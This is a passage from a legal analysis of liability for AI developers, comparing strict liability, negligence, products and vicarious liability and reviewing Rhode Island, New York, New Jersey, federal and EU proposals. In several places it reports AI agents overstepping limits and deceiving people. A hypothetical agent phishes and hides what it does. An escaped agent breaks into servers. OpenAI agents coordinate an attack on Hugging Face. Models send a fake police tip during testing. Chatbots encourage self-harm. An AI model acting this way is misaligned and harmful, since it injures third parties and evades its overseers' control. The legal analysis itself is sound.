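The institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence. Its example of a catastrophe is a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. Under strict liability, survivors of such an attack would not have to prove breach, so they would not need the developer's test results for that purpose, but they might still need its logs to prove that its model had helped.

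The bill would probably cover none of the three invented cases, because the losses are too small. One clause could cover chatbot suicides, since it lets deaths from one developer's models add up over twelve months, but each family might then have to prove that the developer's models had caused 99 other deaths. Because the bill applies only to enormous losses, it would often apply to developers that could not pay for them. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives better incentives in that situation.

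### Can negligence reach the decision to release?

Economists who favour strict liability distinguish between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing that route. If drivers were strictly liable, the driver would take the longer route only if the view was worth the added risk.

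*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) uses the example of an SUV that hits a pedestrian. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making or a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, asking whether they used well-established safety techniques but not whether they should have built that kind of system at all. A developer that followed standard practice would then owe no damages for harm from the remaining risk.

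Strict liability matters most for people who have no dealings with the developer. Customers who get hurt can switch to a competitor, which gives the developer some reason to protect them. A stranger whose identity an AI agent steals can't put that pressure on the developer. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the stranger's loss. The developer would then gain from any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, including research that no court would think to require.

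Weil's third point concerns behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" on such behaviour. A plaintiff suing in negligence has to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and no such precaution exists in these cases.

Ramakrishnan replies that not releasing the model is an obvious precaution. Courts have recognised this kind of negligence. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, nobody should play there. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

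Judges dismiss some claims of this type, often out of deference to social norms, such as the norm that people may drive for pleasure. Ramakrishnan doubts that social norms allow a company to release a system with a significant risk of dangerous behaviour on the grounds that the behaviour is hard to prevent. A developer that told a jury it had released the model knowing it could not reduce the risk would invite punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had tried this defence. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

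The absence of that defense is weak evidence of how courts would treat it, because the litigation is young and a developer that has done any safety testing has a more attractive argument. *Lance* also involved a drug that was supposedly too dangerous for any patient. A general-purpose model may help millions of people and hurt a few, so a jury could well find its release reasonable.

Causation is easier to prove when the plaintiff argues that the developer was negligent to release the model at all, because an unreleased model would not have reached the person who used it. A plaintiff who argues instead that the developer negligently skipped a test has to prove what the test would have changed. But breach is easier to prove for a skipped test than for a release, so a negligence plaintiff faces difficulty on one element or the other. Strict liability would remove both difficulties. The size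 of that advantage depends on whether judges let juries decide that a release was itself negligent, and no court has yet ruled on that question for a frontier model.

### Benefits that developers do not collect

Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, even though the developer does not collect all the benefits. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection, especially for general-purpose models, which have so many uses.

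Suppose a developer would earn $50 million from releasing a model that will cause $80 million of harm no matter how careful the developer is. If courts judge negligence only by the developer's precautions, a careful developer pays nothing and releases the model. Under strict liability, it would lose $30 million, so it holds the model back. That is the right result if nobody else benefits. But if other people would gain $60 million that the developer can't charge for, the release is worth $110 million before counting the harm, and strict liability prevents it even though it would have left society $30 million better off.

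An English judge gave the traditional answer in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a traction engine burned a haystack. The judge held that if the profits from a machine will not cover the damage it does, its use is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". Weil's more generous answer is that the government should subsidise AI development that brings wider benefits, using grants, tax credits or prizes, and leave liability to deal with the harm. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil adds that if AI is as promising as its supporters believe, companies will have strong reasons to invest in it even after paying for the risks.

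In the example, a subsidy of $60 million would solve the problem. Ramakrishnan objects that a developer also makes many smaller decisions about what its model will say. For instance, a user might ask how much of a common medicine is safe to take. Most people who ask this have an innocent reason, but a few may use the answer to hurt themselves. A developer that must pay for every such injury has an incentive to make the model refuse. A general subsidy does not change that incentive, because the developer receives the money whether or not the model answers. Only a subsidy for particular answers would help, and a government would need great expertise to run one.

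The objection is strongest where a person misuses the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empties it. In a second example, a model makes bulk email easier, and a criminal uses it to spread malware. In both cases, the developers only made something useful. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make them pay for that alone, and adds that insurers would struggle to price so wide a range of possible misuse.

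A legislature could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and exempt ordinary ones, such as sending email. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. If the ability to attack critical infrastructure without human help counts as abnormally dangerous, it is unclear whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or even in simple code, should count too. Finding flaws also helps defenders repair their systems. Deciding which capabilities are too dangerous means weighing risks against benefits, which courts already do in negligence cases. A statute could list the covered capabilities in advance, but models change faster than legislatures can update the list.

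Negligence can also discourage useful releases, as Ramakrishnan concedes, because juries make mistakes and defending a suit is expensive. Its advantage is that judges can dismiss whole categories of claims early by ruling that the developer owed no duty. The choice therefore depends partly on facts that nobody has established: how large the uncollected benefits are, how far liability would make developers restrict their models, and how well judges would screen the claims. Ramakrishnan points to vaccines, where liability has probably driven some products from the market. The danger is therefore real, but the vaccine example doesn't establish how serious it would be for AI.

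Different uses of AI may call for different liability rules. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, propose negligence for some applications and harms, and products liability, strict liability or special legislation for others.

### What a trial would no longer examine

To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to investigate how the company behaved. The findings can embarrass a developer, prompt a regulator to act and show other firms what to avoid. If strict liability made that investigation unnecessary, the public might learn less. Ramakrishnan cites studies which found that the harm a lawsuit does to a company's reputation deters it more than the damages it has to pay.

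However, Ramakrishnan does not treat this as a decisive reason to make every plaintiff prove fault. It seems unfair to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others. Plaintiffs would also still have a reason to look for misconduct under strict liability, because finding it can bring them punitive damages. The ChatGPT suits already contain detailed allegations about OpenAI's launch decisions, but they are partly negligence suits, so they cannot show how hard the plaintiffs would have looked if compensation had not depended on fault.

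Judges are more willing to send a case with thin evidence of causation to a jury when the defendant was clearly careless. Under strict liability, a court would have no formal reason to hear about carelessness. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges might still take it into account without saying so, or might become stricter about causation and dismiss suits against culpable developers that would have reached a jury in a negligence case. Ramakrishnan calls the second possibility speculative. A statute can reduce this risk by leaving negligence claims in place, as the Future of Life Institute's bill does, so that a plaintiff can bring both claims and present evidence of carelessness to support the negligence claim.

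### Rhode Island's 2025 bill

Weil helped design a rule much narrower than strict liability for everything a model does. In early 2025, Representative Lauren Carson and Senator Victoria Gu introduced it in Rhode Island as H 5224 and S 358. Gu said it "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI", according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025).

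Weil uses an example to describe the gap in negligence law that strict liability is meant to close. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides what it is doing. The user is innocent and could not have discovered the theft. Under negligence, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible.

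The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), deals with this in several steps.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with copies and some fine-tuned versions. The drafting leaves a gap for fine-tuned versions. A version counts as a new covered model if the extra training cost more than $10 million, and as a derivative of the old one if it cost no more than $1 million. A version that cost $5 million seems to be neither, unless someone has combined it with other software.

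Only people who were not using the model can sue under the bill, and they cannot sue under it for defamation. The chatbot user in Case C therefore cannot use it. The injury must be one that would count as actual harm in a negligence claim. Weil's example suggests that the bill should cover financial loss, but the text does not say so, and a developer would probably dispute it.

The plaintiff must prove that the model factually and proximately caused the injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it. The jury still looks for fault, but in the model's behaviour, and the developer's own care is irrelevant.

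The claim fails if the user, or an intermediary that modified the model, intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. This rule excludes the hospital attack, because the attacker wanted the result. It also excludes most of Ramakrishnan's examples of misuse, including the programming tutor and the email tool.

The same clause has an odd effect in Case B because the developer was also the user. The escaped agent's break-in would be a crime if a person had done it, so the case otherwise seems to suit strict liability. But if the developer could reasonably have anticipated the break-in, the strict liability claim fails, and the company that the agent attacked would have to sue for negligence. This would be an awkward argument for the developer to make, since it would be admitting that the danger was foreseeable.

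Many torts and crimes require intent or knowledge. Fraud, for example, requires knowing that a statement is false. Under the bill, the jury must ask whether a human who acted as the model did, in similar circumstances, would have had the required state of mind. If so, the jury must presume that the model had it too. The developer bears the burden of persuading the jury otherwise, and cannot do so by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

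**Defenses.** A developer avoids strict liability by proving that the model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. If a diagnostic model misses a disease that a competent doctor would also have missed, the developer is not liable. This answers another of Ramakrishnan's worries, that strict liability would discourage useful medical models. The developer also avoids liability if the model performed worse than the user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a human. This second defense adds little, because a plaintiff who cannot show wrongful conduct already has no claim under the bill.

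Ramakrishnan's own proposal for plain malfunctions is closer to the Rhode Island bill than the dispute over strict liability suggests, because under both, liability depends on whether the model behaved in a way that would be seriously wrong in a person. Unlike the bill, Ramakrishnan's rule would still let the developer of the phishing agent win by convincing the jury that it had taken reasonable care, and it might still require the victims to show that the developer's carelessness caused the theft.

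The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) opposed the bill, and the House committee held it for further study on 11 February 2025 (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025). The Senate committee did the same with the Senate version, S 358, on 18 March, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead from 20 June.

### Later bills on the same model

In June 2025, Assembly member Alex Bores introduced a nearly identical bill, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which leaves out the provisions on copies and fine-tuned versions. The bill went back to the committee on science and technology in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

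Carson tried again in February 2026 with H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). The new text includes changes that help each side.

| | Rhode Island and New York, 2025 | Rhode Island, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Only very large and expensive ones | Any AI system |
| Who may sue | People who were not using the model | Anyone injured, including users |
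| What a user or intermediary must have done to block the claim | Intended the conduct, or been able to anticipate it | Intended the conduct, or caused it by negligence |
| Effect of the developer's defenses | Defeat the strict liability claim | Defeat every claim, including negligence |

Users such as the one in Case C could sue under the 2026 version, though they would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. The change to the defenses could leave injured people worse off overall. Suppose a developer knows of a cheap fix for its diagnostic model and carelessly ignores it, but the model still does as well as a competent doctor. A patient whom the fix would have saved can sue for negligence today, but under H 8052 the developer would have a complete defense. The drafting is also loose, since the defenses refer to a "covered model", a term that the new version no longer defines.

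TechNet (2026), a trade association of technology companies, urged the committee not to advance the bill. Its argument that strict liability would remove the incentive to invest in safety is wrong as a general claim, because a developer that pays for every injury saves money whenever a precaution costs less than the injuries it prevents. Its objection to the definition of a developer is stronger, because the definition includes anyone who fine-tunes an existing model, however small the project. TechNet also objected that general-purpose models have no established human standard of care. A jury can compare a diagnostic model with a doctor, but would struggle to find a human equivalent for an agent that does the work of a whole department in an hour.

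TechNet's final objection was that injuries are hard to trace to a particular development decision. Under the bill, plaintiffs must connect the injury to what the model did, but not to the developer's choices. Removing that second requirement is the main purpose of strict liability. The committee held H 8052 for further study in March 2026.

### Whether such rules are premature

In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier criticised S 358 while it was pending. He argues that society has not yet formed its norms about AI and does not fully understand the technology, so judges without technical training could steer its development in ways nobody intended. State governments may also lack the expertise to apply their own statutes. If dozens of states pass different statutes, large laboratories can hire more lawyers, but small companies may not be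 able to afford them. Frazier would prefer Congress to set uniform rules.

Weil draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, but under strict liability nobody has to settle the question first, because a developer pays little if its model turns out to be safe and more if it turns out to be dangerous. Judges also need less technical knowledge, because they don't have to decide which safety practices were reasonable.

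This is a good answer to the complaint about expertise, at least where the model did something plainly wrongful. It is weaker where the harm would be too large for anyone to repair, since compensation afterwards is a poor substitute for a decision beforehand. Waiting does not avoid the problem Frazier describes, because until a legislature acts, judges and juries will keep deciding what reasonable care means for an AI developer under ordinary negligence law.

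Weil also claims that strict liability avoids a patchwork of state rules entirely, because it gives developers no list of requirements to comply with. A developer would not have to build a different model for each state. But the bills in Rhode Island and New York come from one template and already differ on which models they cover, who may sue and what defeats a claim. A company could owe damages for an injury in one state and nothing for the same injury in another, and its insurer would have to account for the difference in its premiums.

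## Treating AI as a product or its acts as the developer's own

A legislature can make developers liable for what their models do without creating a new kind of strict liability, because two older rules could be extended to cover AI. Under products liability, manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, so a court applying it to a model has to treat the model as a product that someone sold. Under vicarious liability, employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, so the court has to treat the model as something like an employee.

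### Whether software is a product

Judges developed products liability for physical goods such as cars, and Ramakrishnan considers it unsettled whether it covers software. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product, and a federal judge in California held in 2023 that some features of social media platforms are products. But a California state judge hearing similar claims in 2023 held that the platforms are not products, though the judge let negligence claims against them proceed. None of these rulings binds the state judge hearing the ChatGPT suits.

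The first major ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 following months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida let most of the suit proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. A chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever a user says is harder to classify, because it results from training but reaches the user only as words.

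The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

### What counts as a defect

A product can be defective because it was made incorrectly, designed unsafely, or supplied without an adequate warning. Most AI claims will concern design or warnings, since copies of a model are normally identical.

Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative. Many states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. In California, once the plaintiff proves that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the manufacturer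 must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If ChatGPT is a product, that rule would relieve the parents in *Raine* of the most technical part of their case on breach, though they would still have to prove causation.

The consumer-expectations test works badly for people who never used the product. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, partly because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The patient in the hospital attack (Case A) could lose for the same reason, since the attacker was the consumer and the model did what the attacker wanted.

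Ramakrishnan also objects that products liability focuses the jury on the finished product, when much of the care that matters in AI development is in the process. Training finds a model's parameters by automated trial and error, so nobody designs them in the ordinary sense. If a developer tested too little and missed a dangerous tendency, a jury asked to compare "alternative designs" will have trouble identifying one. If the developer's staff failed to review suspicious requests, the model itself may not have been defective.

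A plaintiff can usually add a negligence claim to cover such failures. But the same jury hears both claims, and courts sometimes require its findings on them to be consistent. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find the manufacturer negligent in designing a car after finding that the design was not defective.

### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

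The bill partly answers the objection about process by defining "design" broadly to include testing, auditing, fine-tuning and the choice of training data. The definition also covers "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, so a developer could not argue that nobody had designed them. It does not mention employees' monitoring of how customers use a model after release.

A claimant could win in any of four ways, by proving that:

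1. the developer took too little care over the design
2. the developer took too little care over instructions or warnings
3. the system did not live up to an express promise about it
4. the system was in a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken all possible care

Each claim would also require proof of proximate cause. A claimant alleging careless design would generally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not clearly apply that requirement to the strict liability claim, and it does not define "defective condition", so judges would have to choose a test.

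The bill covers many more kinds of harm than ordinary tort law, including financial and reputational injury, mental anguish and emotional distress, even when there is no physical injury. Its heading refers to liability for harm to a "business or consumer", but the section on who may sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. So a developer could argue that the company in Case B, whose servers an escaped agent broke into, has no right to sue. Congress could fix this by adding a few words.

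Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would cover injuries that happened before its enactment if the suit began afterwards. The bill would displace state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections. Californians could therefore probably still rely on their state's more generous rule on proving a design defect.

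### New Jersey's A5607 and the European directive

New Jersey's A5607 would classify chatbots as consumer products. Giella reports that providers, however careful, would have a duty to ensure that using their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user". Read literally, this means a user would have to prove only that using the chatbot caused the injury, whereas ordinary products liability also requires a defect. The user in Case C would find it easier to prove breach but would still have to prove causation, which is the hardest question.

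The bill covers customer-service and productivity chatbots as well as companion chatbots. It also applies to businesses that make a chatbot available, so a small shop with one on its website might owe the same duty as OpenAI. The duty apparently would not protect people who were not using the chatbot. An Assembly committee approved the bill on 19 October 2026, and it was before the Appropriations Committee in mid-November. Another pending New Jersey bill, A5090, would penalise AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain kinds of harm, but a company that had made reasonable efforts would have a defence.

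The EU's Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It does not cover information itself, so the text of an e-book is not a product. In most member states, a manufacturer can argue in its defence that the defect was undiscoverable. It can also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This second defence fails if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The exception matters for chatbots because developers change them often.

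| | AI LEAD Act | New Jersey A5607 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Nearly all AI software | Chatbots | All software, with an exception for non-commercial open-source software |
| Whose losses count | Individuals' losses; the position of businesses is unclear | Users' losses | People's losses, not companies' |
| Emotional harm | Yes | Not specified in Giella's account | Psychological harm that doctors recognise |
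| Purely economic loss | Yes | Not specified in Giella's account | No |
| Position in December 2026 | Not enacted | In committee when last reported | Covers products that reach the market after 8 December |

The directive also does not cover damage to property used only for work. In Case A, the patient could claim for the injury if the model was defective and caused it, but the hospital could not claim for damage to its network.

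### Models that nobody sold

American products liability applies only to people who sell or otherwise distribute a product commercially, which leaves out the internal deployment in Case B.

Most of the incidents that have alarmed Congress fall into the same gap, because a developer testing its own model has not sold it to anyone. Classifying AI as a product would therefore not help the organisations affected. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley listed recent attacks on the US Commerce and Education Departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Australian government, and the websites of companies and universities (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). OpenAI had disclosed some of these intrusions that month. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent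 blame unclear*).

Hawley told the hearing that AI agents are a product and that their makers should be responsible if the agents crash a hospital emergency room (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026)). The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley co-sponsored, would not clearly make a developer responsible for harm from a model it uses internally. The Act's definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own use, but the strict liability claim requires a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", and the ordinary test for a careless design refers to the same moment. A claimant might avoid the problem by arguing that the design was manifestly unreasonable, but Congress could fix it more simply by adding the moment when a developer first runs a model.

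Ramakrishnan identifies several other cases in which the developer has not distributed the model commercially. A thief may steal the model's parameters from a developer that guarded them badly, a foreign government may intercept them on the way to an official test, or an outside tester may turn out to employ a criminal. Negligence law can cover all of these. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

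Open-weight models are a harder case. A court might well find commercial distribution when a company publishes a model to promote its other products, but almost certainly not when a university publishes one for research. The AI LEAD Act refers to "distribution" without requiring a commercial motive, so it might cover both. The EU directive excludes free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

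A legislature could abolish the requirement of a commercial sale or distribution, but Ramakrishnan warns of side effects. Everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects, so a hobbyist who built a free app on someone else's defective model could owe damages for a death. A statute would need to exempt such people. It would also have to address internal systems that protect customers indirectly. If a developer uses one model to watch for misuse of another and the watching model misses an attack, the victim's products liability claim could depend on whether the two models were technically part of the same product. In a negligence case, the court would need to ask only whether the developer had monitored its customers with reasonable care.

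### Wrongs for which nobody has to pay

A plaintiff who can prove both carelessness and causation may still lose the case if the harm is purely financial. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly audited a company, and a lender that relied on their report lost money. New York's highest court held that the accountants did not owe the lender a duty of care. Judges worry that a general duty to prevent economic loss would have no natural limit, since one mistake can cost thousands of strangers money.

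Ramakrishnan illustrates the result with a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts saying plausible things about the market. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's tips can't sue the trader. Under existing doctrine, the victims of a fraudulent model have no better claim, although most people would think the two cases very different.

The law on emotional harm has a similar gap. If a model draws a child into sexual conversations, and the child suffers severe distress but no physical injury, negligence law usually provides no remedy. Courts make exceptions for people who were in physical danger themselves and for some who saw a close relative killed, but customers rarely qualify. In a 2011 New Jersey case, vegetarians could not recover in negligence or products liability for their distress after a restaurant served them meat they had not ordered.

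The gap can also include computer intrusions. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent mass emails to Intel's staff. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's trespass claim because the messages had neither damaged its computers nor interfered with how they worked. The company's claim in Case B could fail for the same reason if the agent only read and copied data, no matter how much the company then spent on investigating.

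The Trump administration has argued that existing liability laws would protect the public better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. But existing law does not make them liable for many of the losses AI causes. Stanciuc reported Weil's warning that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, with nobody legally responsible.

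### Liability for a model as if it were an employee

An employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. Some scholars would apply the same rule to AI. If an AI agent did something that would be fraud if a person did it, the agent's developer or user would be liable. This would close much of the gap, because fraud is a tort even when the loss is purely financial. Doubts about whether a machine can intend anything need not rule out this approach. Ramakrishnan argues that an agent capable of pursuing a goal has an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious.

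One difficulty is that an employer is liable for an employee's act only if the employee has committed a tort, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out. An AI agent has no legal duties, so it cannot breach one. A legislature would have to give agents duties or tell courts to treat agents as having them. Rhode Island's strict liability bills took the second approach by comparing the model with a human.

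Other problems would remain. Suppose a user sends an agent to buy supplies for a party, and the agent defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. An employer is generally not liable for what an employee does outside the job, so under the same rule the stranger might recover nothing. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, it no longer acts for its developer. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a charity that trains a young person who later commits a wrong while working for someone else.

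Judging a model's care can also produce odd results. If a model makes up the claim that a poisonous mushroom is edible, a court might call it careless. If the model took the claim from a database its developer supplied, the model might have behaved reasonably, and the developer would escape vicarious liability even though the mistake was its own. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user shows signs of being suicidal while talking to one model and a week later asks a different model from the same company about nearby tall buildings. The second model was not careless, because it had no information about the danger, but the company could have connected the two conversations.

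Comparing AI with human performance provides a standard for some tasks, but the standard becomes less useful as more people rely on AI. If nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model, their error rate will match the model's, so the model can never be negligent by that standard.

The Hugging Face attack shows a practical difficulty with treating agents as individuals. According to an investigation by the testing organisation METR, more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files to coordinate the attack, and about 700 carried it out (described in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A court would have to decide which agents had committed a wrong, or treat them all as one employee. In a negligence case, it could look directly at how OpenAI had set up and supervised the test.

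Vicarious liability still fits Case B better than it fits the open-weight example, because the developer controlled the agent and was using it for its own purposes. The main dispute would be whether the break-in was part of the agent's job. It should usually count as part of the job if the agent broke in to finish a task its developer had set.

### A wider duty of care

Ramakrishnan prefers to keep negligence and widen developers' duty of care. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did them. Victims of a fraudulent agent could then recover their money by proving that the developer was careless and that this carelessness caused the fraud.

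The duty is deliberately narrow. When OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, in August 2025, some users compared their grief to losing a friend. A general duty to avoid causing severe distress might have let them sue. A general duty to avoid enabling fraud would also be too broad, because it could apply to anyone who taught programming to a student who later became a thief.

Ramakrishnan argues that courts could justify the narrower duty partly because developers made the agents and promised governments that they would guard against such behaviour. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) is also a useful precedent. An investment bank's employee had defrauded an outsider. New York's highest court let the outsider sue the bank for careless supervision, although the loss was purely economic, because the bank allegedly knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. A developer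 that has seen its model deceive people in tests is in a comparable position, and it also built the model, whereas the bank only hired the employee.

The analogy still requires a judge to depart from a rule well over a century old, but a legislature could enact the duty directly. The statute should cover agents that a developer runs as well as those it releases, since otherwise it would not apply to Case B. The legislature would also have to decide which wrongs to include. Ramakrishnan suggests going beyond fraud to false imprisonment, breaches of privacy and computer intrusion, and perhaps to contracts that a malfunctioning customer-service model makes by mistake.

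### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

A duty is of little use to a plaintiff who can't prove the developer breached it. Products liability law in many states partly addresses this problem. A jury may infer a defect from the accident itself if the product failed in a way that normally happens only when something is wrong with it. Negligence law has a similar rule. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, and the court held that he did not have to explain how the owner had been careless.

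Ramakrishnan's rule for plain malfunctions adapts this idea to AI. It would apply if a model's behavior resembled an intentional tort or a crime, or plainly fell short of the safety people are entitled to expect. Examples include encouraging a user to commit suicide and endorsing obviously psychotic beliefs. The jury could then find the developer careless without further evidence, though it would not have to.

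The malfunction rule is a rule of negligence, so it does not depend on a sale. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model as an online sales agent. The model endorses a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. The brother could recover nothing under products liability, but the malfunction rule could let a jury decide whether the developer was careless. The company in Case B could use the rule in the same way if the law also recognised its loss.

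The inference makes sense only if such behaviour usually results from carelessness. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed unauthorised actions by their models within a few weeks of each other. Both may have been careless, but a developer could argue to the jury that even careful developers can't yet prevent such behaviour. The plaintiff could reply that, if nobody could control the agents, it was careless to run them where they could reach other people's computers.

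Under the AI LEAD Act's version, a jury could infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of any specific defect, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. This would help prove causation as well as breach, whereas Ramakrishnan's rule does not address causation. But the defect must have existed at the time of sale or distribution. The rule would also do little to help the user in Case C, because self-harm has many causes and does not ordinarily result from defective software.

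### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute therefore applies to deployers and users as well as developers.

The statute mainly stops a court from treating the model's own decision as an independent event that breaks the chain of responsibility, as a stranger's crime sometimes does. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer in Case B could therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is often the forbidden argument in a form the statute allows. The statute also does not create a duty to prevent economic loss.

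### Two federal proposals from October 2026

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Victims would therefore not need the malfunction inference, which concerns only carelessness. But that change alone would not let them recover economic losses, so the definition of harm in any final bill will matter as much as the standard of liability.

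Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have taken a different approach, through the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law that makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue. Prosecutors must generally prove that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally. The law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like a criminal's confession. But Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that no human at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the current statute to bring a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI, thinks developers will find it harder to deny knowledge after several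 such attacks.

The senators had introduced their AI Agent Accountability Act by 1 October, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). It too will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. As 葉 describes the bill, operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face both if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against either.

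The standard for developers is close to ordinary negligence. That is a low threshold for a crime, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. It would be a familiar standard for a civil claim. Unlike negligence law, the hacking statute already defines a victim's loss to include the reasonable cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring data, so the company in Case B could recover expenses that tort law might treat as purely economic.

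To give victims that claim, Congress would also have to clearly override an older sentence in the same statute that bars civil suits for the negligent design of software. Otherwise, developers would rely on that sentence. Even with the override, the bill would not help someone whom an agent defrauded without breaking into a computer.

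## Misuse by third parties and liability shared among firms

Suppose the patient in the hospital attack (Case A) can prove that a developer's model wrote the malicious code and that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped it. The patient could still lose on proximate cause, because a criminal carried out the attack. Even a patient who wins on that point needs a defendant who can pay. The attacker has vanished, and other firms, such as one that fine-tuned or hosted the model, may share the blame with the developer.

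### When a crime breaks the chain

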